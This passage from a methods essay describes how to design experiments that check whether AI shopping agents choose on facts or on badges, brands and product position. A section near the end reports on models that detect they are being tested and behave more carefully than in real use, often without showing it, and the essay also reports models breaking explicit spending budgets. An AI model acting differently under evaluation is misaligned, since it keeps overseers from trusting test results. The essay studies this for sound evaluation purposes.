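Once a model opens a value, it normally stays in the model's context, so the log can't show whether the model returned to it. To imitate a board whose cells close after viewing, the program can delete each value after the model's next reply, along with any copy in the model's notes. Running both versions would show whether memory changes the result. Some working systems already do something similar by writing long tool results to a file and giving the model a pointer or a short preview, according to *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026). In an experiment with a chemistry simulator, three GPT-5 models did not open the full report in 42 to 60 percent of runs, although their own files often contained the same value.

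The log should record both the request and the text that reached the model. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) applies this rule to search results that the researchers altered, and counts a run only if the altered value reached the model.

A model can also request several cells in one reply, in which case the cells have no order and the model can't stop after seeing the first. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* explains that Claude may do this by default and that a setting limits it to one call per reply. Brian describes an equivalent setting for OpenAI's models in a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Researchers who want to study search order should limit the model to one call per reply, but they should also run some trials with the default, because many real agents will use it.

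If the instructions allow up to six lookups, the model may make all six even if it needs fewer, as happened with the card limits in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment. The simplest precaution is to state no limit. Another is to vary the limit at random and check whether the number of lookups changes with it. The jar and cord columns also help, since a model that opens them is probably making lookups just to reach the limit.

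Knowing a brand can replace looking up a product's attributes. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) had three models choose among ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models picked the real brand in all 670 trials. When an invented brand had better specifications, they chose the real one less than 5 percent of the time, so the name mostly served as a tiebreaker. On the blender board, though, the products look much the same until the agent opens something, so a famous name could easily decide the purchase.

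Invented brand names avoid this problem if they are unknown to the model. Chu and Hou generated candidates, searched the web for existing uses, and asked models whether they recognized any. The tester should also rotate the names among the blenders, in case one name suggests a quiet blender. A second round with real brands would measure how much the names matter.

A penalty for opening cells affects a model's behavior only if the instructions tie it to the model's goal, for example by offering 100 points for choosing the right blender and deducting 2 for each cell opened. Following the badge would then earn 50 points on average, while opening all six noise and price cells and choosing the right blender would earn 88. If each cell opened instead deducted 60 points, it would be sensible to open none.

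Even clear prices may not work. Wu and colleagues found that mentioning a tool's cost tended to make models choose worse calls, and that models often broke explicit budgets. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strong models also overspent, even when told after every call how much they had used. The program should therefore enforce any budget itself. Some trials should also be free, to test whether models make fewer lookups as the price rises.

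Finally, the model may detect that it is being tested and search more carefully than usual. Asking it, or checking its reasoning for signs of this, won't rule it out. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models whose internal activity differed between test questions and ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign that it had detected a test.

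A better control is to make the test more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. By their measure, models suspected a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use. Public collections of chats also gave useful, though weaker, predictions, so researchers outside OpenAI could take the wording of the blender request from one of those.

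The test environment also has to be convincing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test because the environment is artificial and recognising it because of the task. A table full of closed cells is an artificial environment, so the researcher could run the same boards in a realistic copy of a shop. A larger badge effect in the shop would suggest that the model had recognised the plain table as a test and relied less on badges there, although the change of layout could also explain the difference.

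### When facts cost real money

Lookup prices, now a laboratory device, may come into use in real markets. Ventirozos and Shardlow (2026), in *Paying to Know*, propose a market in which buying agents pay sellers, testers and reviewers for verified product facts. A listing would show a few facts for free and charge for the rest. Two new systems could handle the payments. With x402, a website can charge a tiny fee before it returns a piece of data, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) establishes that the user authorized what the agent spends.

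In one example, an agent looks for a used hatchback under £9,000. It pays £0.25 for a summary of the car's service history, £1.50 for fuller records and a small fee to check for past write-offs or unpaid loans. It puts about £20 towards an independent inspection only if the car still looks good. In the other example, the user needs a replacement car engine belt, which costs £15 to £35. The agent pays a fraction of a penny to confirm that the belt fits, £0.03 for the supplier's record of returns and disputes, and £0.05 for a certificate of materials.

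Ventirozos and Shardlow use the familiar stopping rule of buying a fact only while its expected benefit exceeds its price. At their prices, most relevant facts about a single product would easily be worth buying. If a £25 belt has a 10 percent chance of not fitting, and a wrong belt is worthless, checking is worth up to £2.50. The cost becomes important when there are many products. Buying the supplier record and the certificate for each of 200 belts would cost £16 in total, about as much as a cheap belt.

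An agent in such a market would have to use free information to choose which products are worth paying to look up, and a badge or a high position could have its main influence on that choice. The blender test can measure this by counting how often the agent's first paid lookup is for the badged product. It could also include a seller who gives away flattering facts and charges for the others. Ventirozos and Shardlow list strategic non-disclosure among the ways their market could go wrong. Their paper is a proposal with illustrative prices and no measurements, so it doesn't show whether agents would buy facts sensibly.

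### What would count against reliance

A researcher should decide before running the test what result would clear the model of relying on surface cues. Chandramouli and Gernand required the whole 95 percent interval for the effect to lie between −10 and +10 points. This is stricter than requiring no significant effect, because a small experiment can find no significant effect just because its estimate is imprecise.

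The invented agent fails the rule for the badge effect under free search, where its interval runs from 21 to 37 points. The result with everything visible, 9 points with an interval from 5 to 13, would be inconclusive. An agent with the same interval of 4 points either way could pass with any estimate below 6 points.

A small badge effect doesn't by itself show that an agent chooses on facts, because an agent that bought at random would show no badge effect either. The noise effect should also be large, and when the badge is on the wrong blender, the agent should usually open the cells that identify the right one and buy it. If the badge sways purchases in the forced jar-and-cord trials but not under free search, the agent evidently relies on facts instead of the badge when it can look them up. If the badge has no influence in either condition, the agent doesn't rely on it, but a more persuasive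 badge might still sway the agent.

The same standard applies to position and brand, and the same boards can test for both because the product order is random and the brand names rotate. An agent could ignore every badge and still buy whichever blender comes first. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the first of two products in 56.3 percent of trials. When each product appears equally often in each position, this preference cancels out in the average, so testers will see it only if they calculate it separately.
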